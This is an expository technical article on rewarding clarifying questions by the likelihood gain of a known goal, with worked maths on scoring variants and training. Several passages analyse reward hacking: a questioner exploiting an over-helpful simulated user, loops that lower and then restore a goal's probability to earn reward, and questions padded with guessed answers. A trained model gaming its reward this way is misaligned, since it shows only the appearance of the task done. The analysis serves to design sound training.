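# Rewarding clarifying questions by how much the user's replies raise the likelihood of a known goal or answer

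## Unclear requests, simulated users and the probability of a text

A clarifying question asks for something that a request left out, as when a waiter asks whether a customer who ordered coffee takes milk. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can ask such questions too, but most seldom do by default. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to ask them in simulated conversations. A second language model plays the user and is given what that user wants. The model in training asks it questions and is rewarded according to how much the replies raise the probability of the user's true goal or a good final answer. The model in training never sees that goal or answer.

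*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), one of the first papers to use the method, gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe without mentioning a diet, a favourite sauce or a cooking method. A vegetarian needs a different recipe from a lover of Neapolitan cooking, who would be happiest with a traditional lasagna, but both may have typed the same words. A model that answers at once has to guess between them or write something generic. Knowing more about cooking would not help, because the missing information is about the user.

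Factual questions can fail in the same way. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a question about a company's accounts: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A standard model answers immediately and wrongly combines the two. Asking which year the user meant would have resolved the ambiguity.

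Models often recognise such gaps and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries labelled for ambiguity. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80% of them. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so that figure overstates how well they tell the two apart. When given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked most often, from the Claude family, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous queries.

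The models in that test, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) covers somewhat newer ones, with 100 sessions per model on office tasks where details were missing and the model had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Office work and search queries are too different to infer a trend from the two sets of figures, but models evidently differ a great deal in how often they ask.

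### Why ordinary training gives a question no credit

Developers usually shape a chat model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare candidate responses and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that annotators normally see the conversation so far and rank options for the next turn only. The benefit of a clarifying question comes two turns later, when the model uses the user's reply, so annotators never see it. They compare the question with a response that already gives a complete answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators therefore lean towards complete but presumptuous answers.

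They offer this as speculation, and it is hard to test from outside the companies that hold the preference data. Some support comes from a 2023 study by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, cited by Andukuri and colleagues, in which RLHF was associated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues propose delaying the judgement until the annotator has answered the question and read what the model then produces. The annotator then ranks it against the direct answer. In their experiments, simulated users stand in for the annotators. Rewarding a question by the probability of a known text also delays judgement until the user has replied, but it replaces the annotator's ranking with that probability.

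### Valuing a question by its likely answer

The idea that a question's value depends on what its answer adds is much older than chat assistants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) refers to Eric Horvitz's principles for interactive software, which include using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties about a user's goals while considering the burden of asking.

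Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, turned the idea into a trained model for help forums. Their example is a forum user who needs help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Asking for the Ubuntu version is sensible. Asking for the make of the wifi card is pointless, since no answer would help. Asking whether the user runs one exact version with one exact kernel is too narrow, since the likely reply is "no". Their model scores each candidate by its expected value of perfect information:

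$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p, q)\, U(p + a)$$

Here $p$ is the post, $q$ is the question, $a$ runs over possible answers, and $U$ measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. As an invented example, suppose the narrow question gets a "yes" 5% of the time, with $U = 0.9$, and a "no" otherwise, with $U = 0.1$. Its value is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. If the version question gets a useful answer 90% of the time, with $U = 0.8$, and a useless one otherwise, with $U = 0.1$, its value is 0.73.

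The model learned from 77,097 sets of post, question and answer, and it chose among ten questions that people had asked under similar posts rather than writing its own. In the human judgements that Rao and Daumé collected for evaluation, pairs of experts rarely agreed on the single best question (an agreement score of 0.15, where 1 is perfect), yet one expert's best question was nearly always acceptable to the other (0.87). Grading a model by how closely its question resembles the one a person asked would therefore mark down many good questions, which is a reason to look at the answers instead.

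By 2023 language models could write free-form questions without any special training. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 to interview people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a form should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases. Across 388 participants, including the comparison groups, the interviews were often more informative than instructions the users wrote themselves. But prompting does not train the model to ask better questions, and Andukuri and colleagues say it frequently produces irrelevant ones.

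M R and colleagues give a recent version of the formula, which adds a baseline:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y} \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_{y} \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $a$ is the question, $h$ the conversation so far, $o$ the user's reply, $y$ the final output and $U$ its worth to the user. The left-hand term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing a reply, averaged over possible replies. The right-hand term is the best it can expect by answering now. This baseline is the same for every candidate question, so subtracting it does not change which one ranks highest, and Rao and Daumé could omit it. The baseline matters when the assistant may also choose not to ask. A question whose reply would change nothing is then worth zero, and if asking it would try the user's patience even slightly, answering now is the better choice.

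Neither formula is easy to compute in open conversation, because someone has to supply $U$ and the probability of each reply a user might give.

### The five parts of the method

Training can avoid both difficulties because the designers start from cases where they already know the hidden intent, meaning what the user wants but has not said. They replace the average over all replies with one simulated reply, and $U$ with the probability of a known text. The method needs five parts.

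1. The questioner is the model in training. It sees the request and the dialogue so far, and nothing of the hidden intent.
2. The simulated user is another language model. Its instructions contain the hidden intent, and it answers the questioner's questions. In the pasta case its instructions might describe a vegetarian who likes basil.
3. The reference text is the text whose probability counts. It can be a statement of the user's goal, a short correct answer, or a gold response, which is a full reply (here, a complete vegetarian recipe) that somebody wrote with the hidden intent in view.
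4. The scoring model is a language model that reads the dialogue and supplies the probability of the reference text. The questioner itself can do this job, or a separate copy whose weights stay fixed throughout training can do it; such a copy is a frozen scorer.
5. The training update changes the questioner so that high-scoring questions become more common.

The method works only if the simulated user is somewhat unhelpful. If it revealed the whole persona in reply to "Can you tell me more?", a vague question would score as well as a precise one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that a questioner trained with an over-helpful simulator tends to exploit the reward without learning to ask. They use a strict simulator that reveals details only in reply to specific and relevant questions. M R and colleagues, whose assistant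 clarifies requests for images, similarly instruct their simulated user never to volunteer details. Real users often volunteer more, so these strict simulators are useful for training but shouldn't be taken as realistic models of how people talk.

### Teacher forcing and log-likelihood

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In teacher forcing, the software instead feeds the model a fixed text and, at each position, reads off the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Together, these probabilities measure how likely the text is under the model.

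A very short reference text might be "Vegetarian pesto pasta", with each word treated as one token. The context contains the request for a recipe and the user's reply ruling out meat. The scoring model might give "Vegetarian" a probability of 0.5, then "pesto" 0.1, because many other sauces would fit, then "pasta" 0.8. The probability of the whole text is the product, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04.

Products like this shrink very fast. A reference of 200 tokens that the model found about equally predictable would have a probability near 10⁻⁹³. So implementations add logarithms:

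$$\log P(y \mid c) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $c$ is the context and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the reference text. This sum is the log-likelihood. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and the three tokens contribute −0.69, −2.30 and −0.22, which makes −3.22 nats. Values closer to zero mean a more expected text. The single token "pesto" accounts for more than 70% of the total, so a reply that makes one surprising word predictable can move the score more than a reply that slightly helps all the others.

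Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised value, −3.22 / 3 = −1.07 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.34. Without this division, a 30-token goal that was equally predictable per token would score around −32 nats, and long references would outweigh short ones in training that mixes the two. Deng and colleagues normalise for this reason. Andukuri and colleagues rank dialogues against the same gold response, so dividing by its length would not change the order.

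The log-likelihood is computed for one exact wording. "Pasta with pesto, no meat" would please the same user but has a different log-likelihood. Most systems of this kind use the likelihood gain as the reward, which is the reference text's log-likelihood with the user's reply in the context minus its log-likelihood without it.

### Group-relative advantage

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train the questioner. The questioner generates several questions, each receives a reward, and the update makes the better ones more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, compares outputs only with others for the same prompt. A question's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four candidate questions receive rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the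 mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.37, and the advantages are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Every token in a question receives that question's advantage, and clipping limits how far each update can move the probabilities. *DAPO* (2025) keeps the same advantage but raises the upper clipping limit, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster, and drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.

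When all the questions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the questioner learns nothing from that request. A questioner that has stopped asking would be stuck this way, since its samples would all be abstentions with a likelihood gain of zero. When the rewards are nearly equal, dividing by their small standard deviation inflates the differences, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for groups of answers with little variation in correctness. A tiny difference in reward between two equally good questions can then affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

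Three systems that score questions by likelihood fill in the parts as follows.

| Part | STaR-GATE, by Andukuri and colleagues | Clarifier for tool-using agents, by Deng and colleagues | CIGAsk, by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Mistral 7B Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B in the ablation runs | Qwen2.5, at 3B and 7B parameters |
| Simulated user | Mixtral 8x7B with a written persona | Strict simulator with a customer's goal | GPT-4o with the true meaning of the question |
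| Reference text | Full gold response by GPT-4 | Cleaned-up statement of the goal | Short gold answer from the dataset |
| Scoring model | Frozen copy of the original questioner | The questioner itself, as it changes | Frozen reference model |
| Training update | Fine-tuning on the best of ten dialogues | DAPO | GRPO, with a separate advantage for each question |

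## How the likelihood gain is calculated and what it measures

Published systems use three versions of the score. All start from the log-likelihood of the reference text after the user has replied, but they differ in what they subtract from it. In the formulas, $x$ is the conversation before the question, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the user's reply, $G$ is the reference text and $S$ is the probability the scoring model gives.

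The after-only score subtracts nothing:

$$R_{\text{after}} = \log S(G \mid x, Q, A)$$

Andukuri and colleagues rank dialogues this way, with a whole simulated conversation of up to three turns in the place of $Q$ and $A$.

The before/after gain subtracts the log-likelihood that the reference text had before the question:

$$R_{\text{gain}} = \log S(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log S(G \mid x)$$

Deng and colleagues use this version and divide both terms by the number of tokens in the goal. Their scoring model's prompt contains a request to summarize the user's hidden profile and intent, then the dialogue, then the words "User Intent Summary:". They then feed in the true goal by teacher forcing. For the "after" term, the prompt has one extra line with the question and the reply. If the questioner abstains, nothing new enters the context, so the two terms are equal and the reward is zero.

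The reply-removal gain keeps the question in both contexts and takes out only the reply:

$$R_{\text{reply}} = \log S(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log S(G \mid x, Q)$$

CIGAsk, by Li and colleagues, uses this version and does not divide by the length of its short gold answers. It clips the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats and multiplies the result by 0.3, so the reward for one question ranges from −0.15 to 0.6. All gains above the upper limit get the same reward, so a reply that raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.8 is rewarded the same as one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.8.

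In the pasta example, the user has already ruled out meat. The questioner then asks about the sauce, and the reply raises the probability of "pesto" from 0.1 to 0.6 and leaves the probabilities of the other two tokens of "Vegetarian pesto pasta" unchanged. The probability of the whole text rises from 0.04 to 0.24, and its log-likelihood from −3.22 to −1.43. The after-only score is −1.43. The before/after gain is 1.79 nats (the natural logarithm of 6), or 0.60 per token. Calculating the reply-removal gain also requires the probability of the text when the scoring model has seen the question but no reply.

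### The gain as pointwise mutual information

Suppose for now that the scoring model's probabilities are exactly right. They then match $P$, the true frequencies of goals and replies among the users in the training set-up. Bayes' theorem ties the probability of the goal after the reply to its probability before the reply:

$$P(A \mid x, Q)\; P(G \mid x, Q, A) = P(G \mid x, Q)\; P(A \mid x, Q, G)$$

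Deng and colleagues add one premise. The user had the goal before the assistant asked anything, so the question alone should not change its probability, and $P(G \mid x, Q) = P(G \mid x)$. Dividing both sides by $P(A \mid x, Q)\,P(G \mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{P(G \mid x, Q, A)}{P(G \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(A \mid x, Q, G)}{P(A \mid x, Q)}$$

The left side is the before/after gain, and the right side is the pointwise mutual information between the reply and the goal. It compares how often a user with this goal would give this reply with how often users in general would give it. In the pasta case the ratio is 6, so someone who wants vegetarian pesto pasta is six times as likely to give that reply as the average user at that point in the conversation. A reply that every user would give has a ratio of 1 and gets no reward, however long it is.

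Single rewards are noisy because each one is calculated from one user's replies. Suppose a user wants one of ten equally likely sauces. "Which sauce would you like?" earns log 10 = 2.30 nats whichever sauce the user wants. "Is it pesto?" also earns 2.30 nats if the user wants pesto, but only 0.11 if they want any of the other nine, because a "no" rules out just one sauce. Its average is 0.33 nats. If a training step samples a user who wants pesto, both questions get the same reward, so it takes an average over many users to show reliably that the first question is better.

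The average of the pointwise quantity over goals and replies is the expected information gain, or mutual information, which measures how much the reply reduces uncertainty about the goal. Software can compute this average directly when the possible goals form a list. *CLARINET* (2024), which trains a language model to ask questions that help find the item a user is searching for, does this for a competing method that it compares with its own. To get the reply probabilities, a small language model answers each possible question for each candidate item. The users in Deng and colleagues' work have open-ended goals and no such list, so the method uses the gain from one simulated reply in place of the average.

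*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gain tracks real progress in Twenty Questions, where the reference text is the secret word. Two small Qwen3 models were given transcripts of games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, and the probability they assigned to the secret word was measured after every turn. This probability rose as the games went on, and rose more in games that ended in a correct guess. In a second test, the questioner generated eight questions per turn and the software kept the one with the largest gain. This raised the success rate for all three model sizes. But because the software used the secret word to choose, it also favoured narrow questions that happened to match it, so some of the improvement may be luck.

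### The effect of the question's own wording

The premise holds for real or simulated users because the questioner sees only the conversation, not the goal, when it writes its question. Its choice of question therefore gives no information about the user's goal beyond what the conversation already gives.

It need not hold for a scoring model, which reads the question's words along with everything else. In the text that language models learn from, a question about pesto usually has pesto somewhere nearby. If the questioner asks "Would you like pesto or a tomato sauce?", the scoring model may raise "pesto" from 0.1 to 0.3 before the user has said anything. The before/after gain then has two parts:

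$$\log\frac{S(G \mid x,Q,A)}{S(G \mid x)} = \log\frac{S(G \mid x,Q,A)}{S(G \mid x,Q)} + \log\frac{S(G \mid x,Q)}{S(G \mid x)}$$

The first part on the right is the reply-removal gain, here log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 nats. The second part is the effect of the question's wording, here log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 nats. They sum to the earlier 1.79 nats, so more than 60% of the reward in this invented case comes from the questioner naming the right sauce. This reward encourages the questioner to fill its questions with plausible details.

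Models do sometimes answer their own questions. When Li and colleagues removed the part of their reward that governs when to ask, a common failure was an output with both a question and a plausible answer to it, which left the simulated user nothing to respond to. The before/after gain would reward an invented answer that happened to be right. The reply-removal gain would give no credit for it, because the invented answer appears in both of the contexts being compared and its effect cancels out.

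The reply-removal gain can also be distorted, because the term it subtracts depends on the question. If a questioner guesses badly and asks "Tomato or cream?", the scoring model might lower the probability of "pesto" to 0.05. The user rejects both and asks for pesto, and the probability rises to 0.6. The reply-removal gain is log(0.6/0.05) = 2.48 nats, against 0.69 for the question that named pesto. The bad guess scores higher because it first lowered the probability of the right answer. Li and colleagues' limit of 2.0 nats would reduce the bad guess's gain but still leave it above 0.69.

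### The expected gain when the scoring model is wrong

In both distortions, the scoring model's probabilities are wrong. An exact formula gives what such a model rewards on average, and deriving it takes three steps.

Before the question, the scoring model's average surprise at the true goal is the average of $-\log S(G \mid x)$ over users. This equals the true uncertainty about the goal, its entropy $H(G \mid x)$, plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true frequencies and the scoring model's probabilities, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise:

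$$D_{\text{before}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,S(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

After the reply, the average surprise splits in the same way. The remaining uncertainty is $H(G \mid x, Q, A)$, and the penalty, averaged over replies, is

$$D_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x,Q,A)\,\|\,S(\cdot \mid x,Q,A)\big)\Big]$$

The expected before/after gain is the first surprise minus the second. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information $I$, so

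$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{gain}}] = I(G; A \mid Q, x) - D_{\text{after}} + D_{\text{before}}$$

The plus sign in front of $D_{\text{before}}$ means that a question also earns reward for correcting an earlier mistake by the scoring model. Suppose half the users who type a certain request want a vegetarian dish and half want lasagne, while the scoring model puts 10% on vegetarian and 90% on lasagne. The questioner asks something irrelevant, and both kinds of user reply that the meal is for Friday. The reply gives no information about the goal, but suppose the longer conversation moves the scoring model to 50% each. Dialogues with users who want a vegetarian dish then gain log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 nats, and dialogues with users who want lasagne lose 0.59. The average gain is 0.51 nats, all of it from $D_{\text{before}}$. A reply that revealed the goal would earn 1.20 nats on average, of which only 0.69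 is information about the user.

All questions asked at the same point in a conversation share the same $D_{\text{before}}$, so this term doesn't affect how they rank against each other. It does affect how they compare with staying silent, which earns zero. In the example, the pointless question scores half a nat higher than silence. Questions are ranked by $I - D_{\text{after}}$, so one can also score higher than another by leaving the scoring model better calibrated.

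For the reply-removal gain, the pre-reply penalty becomes the divergence between $P(\cdot \mid x)$ and $S(\cdot \mid x, Q)$. This divergence varies by question and is larger for misleading ones, which is why "Tomato or cream?" scored so well.

If the scoring model's probabilities before the reply were the average of its probabilities after each possible reply, the expected likelihood gain could never exceed the true information in the reply, though it could still fall below it. This is because KL divergence is convex, so $D_{\text{before}}$ could never exceed $D_{\text{after}}$. *InfoPO* (2026) uses the same condition in a theorem about a related reward, which depends on how much a user's feedback changes the model's own next action. It defines the "before" probabilities as that average, which makes the expected reward equal to the mutual information between feedback and action. A scoring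 model that reads the dialogue without the reply does not compute this average. In the Friday example, it gave vegetarian 10% before the reply and 50% after every possible reply, so the average was 50%, not 10%.

It is hard to say how much this matters in trained systems, but one control experiment gives some evidence. Andukuri and colleagues tracked the log-likelihood of the gold response across rounds of training, both for normal conversations and for ones in which the simulated user answered from a different, randomly chosen persona. The likelihood also rose with the wrong persona, though it stayed much lower. They attribute this to overlap between personas, since a bistro owner's replies might happen to suit a retired profiler who likes to cook. The formula suggests a second possible cause. Their gold responses are personal (one greets an astrophysicist called Zara by name and mentions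 her love of sailing), and a personal conversation about anyone may raise the probability that the scoring model assigns to a response in that style. Comparing the right persona with the wrong one at least isolates the part of the gain that is specific to the user.

Li and colleagues describe their gain as relative to the scoring model and connect it to predictive V-information, which measures how much evidence helps a restricted class of predictors. On that reading, a reply that the scoring model cannot use produces no gain, even if a person would find it decisive.

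The identity holds for the full sum of log-probabilities. Dividing by the goal's length, as Deng and colleagues do, gives a nat of information about a short goal more weight than a nat about a long one. Also, $P$ describes the users the designers invented, so if their personas include too few vegetarians, a question about diet will receive too little reward.

### Adding up the gains of several turns

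A conversation can contain several questions. With the before/after gain, the "after" term of one turn is the "before" term of the next, so everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log S(G \mid h_t) - \log S(G \mid h_{t-1})\big] = \log S(G \mid h_T) - \log S(G \mid h_0)$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation after turn $t$. Reply-removal gains leave out the effect of each question's wording, so their sum equals the whole conversation's gain only if those effects sum to zero. The table extends the pasta example to three questions, using invented numbers.

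| Question about | Probability before | With the question, no reply | With the reply | Before/after gain | Reply-removal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foods to avoid | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Pesto or tomato sauce | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| Cream in the pesto | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sum | | | | 3.18 | 2.77 |

The conversation as a whole raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.24, a gain of 3.18 nats. The before/after column adds up to exactly that, but the reply-removal column does not, and its last row shows a loophole. The question about cream lowers the scoring model's probability and the user's "no" restores it, so the questioner earns 0.69 nats for an exchange with no net gain. It could repeat this with a question about garlic. Li and colleagues limit the problem by allowing at most three questions per conversation and also rewarding the final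 answer, and they do not report a questioner that learned to exploit the loophole.

The before/after gain is safe from such loops because of a known result in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can assign a number, called a potential, to every state and reward each step by the change in potential without altering which behaviour is best. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, single steps around a loop can still carry positive rewards, but the total reduces to the same boundary term for every behaviour, so going round in circles gains nothing. The before/after gain has this form, with the log-likelihood of the reference text as the potential.

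When a conversation ends, the theorem requires the potential to return to zero. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, states this condition and uses the theorem to justify a before/after reward. It calls the result a soundness argument and claims no strict guarantee, because its training normalises rewards within groups and only approximates the potential. Systems that reward questions by likelihood gain do not subtract the final potential. Deng and colleagues intend this, since the gain is their whole reward and the questioner should try to end with a likely goal. But when a system adds the gain to a reward for correct answers, the gain can change which behaviour scores best overall.

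The cancellation also requires that nothing else happens between questions. In Deng and colleagues' customer-service setting, the agent calls tools between questions, and a tool result can itself raise or lower the goal's likelihood. The questions' gains therefore sum to the whole conversation's gain minus the tools' contribution. Deng and colleagues train on single decision points, so they don't need the sum.

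Two other systems reward every turn. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains search agents, models that look things up over several turns, and rewards each search by how much it raises the length-normalised log-likelihood of the correct answer. To avoid a separate pass through the model for each turn, it appends one copy of the answer per turn to the end of the transcript and restricts each copy's attention to the text up to its turn. This gives the same numbers in one pass.

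Auzina and colleagues reward each question in Twenty Questions by the rise in the log-probability of the secret word, but set negative changes to zero. They do this because large negative values otherwise outweighed the reward for winning, and training went noticeably worse. As a result, the rewards no longer add up to the total change in log-probability. If one turn halves the probability and the next restores it, the two turns earn 0.69 nats for no net gain. Their reward also penalizes redundant questions and extra turns, which discourages such detours.

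*InfoPO* also gives a lower bound on how much total gain a task needs. If the hidden intent is one of $M$ equally likely options, an agent that wants to identify it with probability at least $1-\delta$ must collect, in expectation, at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

nats, where $h(\delta)$ is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability $\delta$. For eight options and a 90% success rate this comes to 2.08 − 0.33 − 0.19 = 1.56 nats. A yes/no reply carries at most 0.69, so two such questions cannot be enough. The bound says what is necessary, and an agent can collect that much and still answer badly.

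### A worked case: exchanging a pair of sneakers

Deng and colleagues report the scores for two questions asked at the same point in a simulated shop conversation. The customer, Olivia Lopez, wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10. Her goal also includes her postcode, the order number and the number of the gift card she wants to use. Before any question is asked, the goal's log-likelihood is −3.2649 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.038.

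One question is whether she still wants the gray leather sneakers in size 10. She says yes and repeats her request. The log-likelihood falls from −3.2649 to −3.3193, so the reward is about −0.054.

The other question is how she wants to pay. She gives the gift card number, which is part of the goal. The log-likelihood rises to −2.6153 and the reward is 0.6496, so the typical token probability nearly doubles to 0.073.

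The drop in the confirmation case can only come from the scoring model's predictions, which got slightly worse once it had read the extra exchange. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to a "length penalty", since the exchange adds text to the context without adding meaning, but their formula contains no such penalty. It divides by $L$, the number of tokens in the goal, which is the same before and after, and it does not include the length of the context. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that irrelevant context makes the goal harder to predict, which is consistent with the drop coming from the model's predictions. Some of the difference could also come from the prompt, because the "after" version has an extra line.

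A redundant confirmation carries no information, so a perfect scoring model would give it a reward of zero, the same as abstaining. The −0.054 it received here, which ranks it below abstaining, is a quirk of one small model on one dialogue, and another scoring model might just as well have given +0.05. The reward includes no penalty for taking the customer's time. The payment question's 0.65 is twelve times as large in magnitude and much less likely to be an accident. Deng and colleagues give no score for the goal with the payment question but without the customer's reply, so we don't know how much of the 0.65 comes from the question's wording. Both questions mention the gray leather sneakers in size 10, though, so those words cannot explain the gap between their rewards.

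### Comparing questions from the same context

The sneaker example also shows what happens to the "before" term in training. A group of three outputs for this context could contain the payment question, the confirmation and an abstention, with before/after gains of 0.6496, −0.0543 and 0. The mean gain is 0.198 and the standard deviation is 0.320, so the group-relative advantages are +1.41, −0.79 and −0.62.

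With the after-only score, the three values are −2.6153, −3.3193 and −3.2649. The last belongs to the abstention, which gets the likelihood of the unchanged context. Each value is 3.2649 lower than the corresponding gain, so the mean drops by the same amount, the standard deviation stays the same, and the advantages are again +1.41, −0.79 and −0.62. Subtracting the "before" term doesn't affect the comparison between candidates that share one context. Andukuri and colleagues can therefore leave it out when they pick the best of ten dialogues about the same task and persona.

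This makes one of Deng and colleagues' results puzzling. A version they trained on the "after" term alone had an average success rate of 12.8%, against 17.8% for the full gain, and they conclude that likelihood alone is not enough to encourage informative questions. But they draw eight outputs per prompt from a single context, so by the arithmetic above the two rewards should give the same advantages, and something else must have differed. It may have been the treatment of abstentions. If the after-only version did not score them with the likelihood of the unchanged context, the comparison between asking and abstaining would change, and that version did ask more often, 2.4 times per task against 1.3. The gap could also come from ordinary variation between training runs. The paper's description is not enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

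Even within one context, the term that the reply-removal gain subtracts varies across the group, because it contains the question. This gain can therefore rank two questions in the opposite order from the before/after gain, as it did with "Tomato or cream?"

The "before" term matters for every version once the turns in a group have different histories. Li and colleagues normalise rewards across all the questions in a group of conversations, regardless of turn. Wang and colleagues do the same with searches, and Auzina and colleagues compare the same turn number across sixteen games that have already diverged. In the pasta table, the questions about sauce and cream both end at a probability of 0.24, so the after-only score gives both −1.43, even though the cream question left the probability unchanged. The before/after gain is 1.79 for the sauce question and 0 for the cream question.

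## Training on the dialogues that make a gold response most likely

When all the candidate dialogues start from the same request, a ranking is enough to train on, and the simplest method is to train the model to imitate the top dialogue. STaR-GATE, which Andukuri and colleagues at Stanford University released in March 2024, does this. Its name combines two earlier methods. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, trains a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. GATE, short for Generative Active Task Elicitation, is the name Li, Tamkin and colleagues gave to interviews like the ones GPT-4 held about news articles. STaR-GATE applies STaR's method to dialogues, keeping the one that makes a gold response most likely.

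### One round of STaR-GATE

Andukuri and colleagues took 550 requests, such as "What must I do to prepare for a job interview", from a public collection of prompts to chat assistants. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas, each based on two examples drawn from a hand-picked set of 21. The researchers put 250 requests and 50 personas in each of two training halves, and the other 50 requests and 10 personas in the test set. Pairing every request with every persona in the same part gives 12,500 pairs in each training half and 500 in the test set, or 25,500 in total. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote one gold response of at most ten sentences, using only the persona and the request, with no dialogue.

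Mistral-7B plays the questioner and receives the request and the user's first name. Its prompt tells it to ask a short open-ended question and not to answer the request, and threatens it with a $2,000 charge for answering. Mixtral-8x7B plays the user. Its prompt contains the persona and tells it to reply in under three sentences and never to solve the request. The two models talk for one, two or three turns, and the number varies so that the questioner does not adapt to a single dialogue length.

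For every pair, the software runs ten such dialogues, computes each one's after-only score with the frozen original Mistral, and keeps the dialogue with the highest score. One round covers one training half, so it samples and scores 125,000 dialogues and keeps 12,500.

Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the questions in the kept dialogues. The user's replies stay in the context, but training masks their tokens out of the loss, so the questioner learns to ask good questions after such replies without also learning to write the replies.

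Each round fine-tunes the original Mistral on dialogues generated by the previous round's model, so improvements carry over only through the dialogues. Rounds alternate between the two halves of the training set, so a model never generates dialogues about requests or personas it has just trained on. Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds.

The published example shows how this training changes the model's questions and advice. When asked to help Zara, the astrophysicist, prepare for a job interview, the untrained Mistral asked about the industry, the role and the company culture. It then wrote a ten-point list that would suit most applicants, including advice to dress professionally. The trained model asked about her background, her strengths and weaknesses, and what attracted her to the organisation. The simulated Zara said she sometimes struggles to put her thoughts in plain words, and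 the model's first piece of advice was to practise explaining complex ideas simply.

The persona mentions no such weakness, so Mixtral made it up to answer the question. The trained model's question also covers about five topics, although the prompt asks for a "bite-sized" one. The score doesn't account for the user's effort, so it doesn't discourage questions that cover many topics. One example can't show that the trained model combines topics more often than the untrained one, which also asked about three things.

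STaR-GATE's prompt requires the model to ask a question at every turn, and the software sets the number of turns, so the model never decides whether to ask. The method can therefore teach a model what to ask, but not when asking is worthwhile.

### Keeping the model able to answer

A model that trains only on questions may lose its ability to answer. Andukuri and colleagues therefore added a step to each round. After the software chooses the best dialogue, the previous round's model reads it and answers the request, choosing the most probable token each time. The software appends this answer to the dialogue, and fine-tuning covers both the questions and the answer.

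The purpose is to keep the new model's responses close to the previous model's. The KL divergence between them measures the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{n-1} \,\|\, P_n) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{n-1}}\big[\log P_{n-1}(r \mid t, s^{*})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{n-1}}\big[\log P_n(r \mid t, s^{*})\big]$$

Here $t$ is the request, $s^{*}$ the chosen dialogue, $r$ a response, $P_{n-1}$ the previous round's model and $P_n$ the new one. The first term does not depend on the new model, so training only has to increase the second expectation, the probability the new model gives to responses that the old model would write, to reduce the divergence. Fine-tuning on such a response does this only roughly, because it uses one response per dialogue to represent the old model's whole range of responses.

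The model that wrote the appended answer was given only the request and the dialogue, so its answer, unlike the gold response, cannot draw on facts about the user that appear only in the persona.

### Controls and win rates

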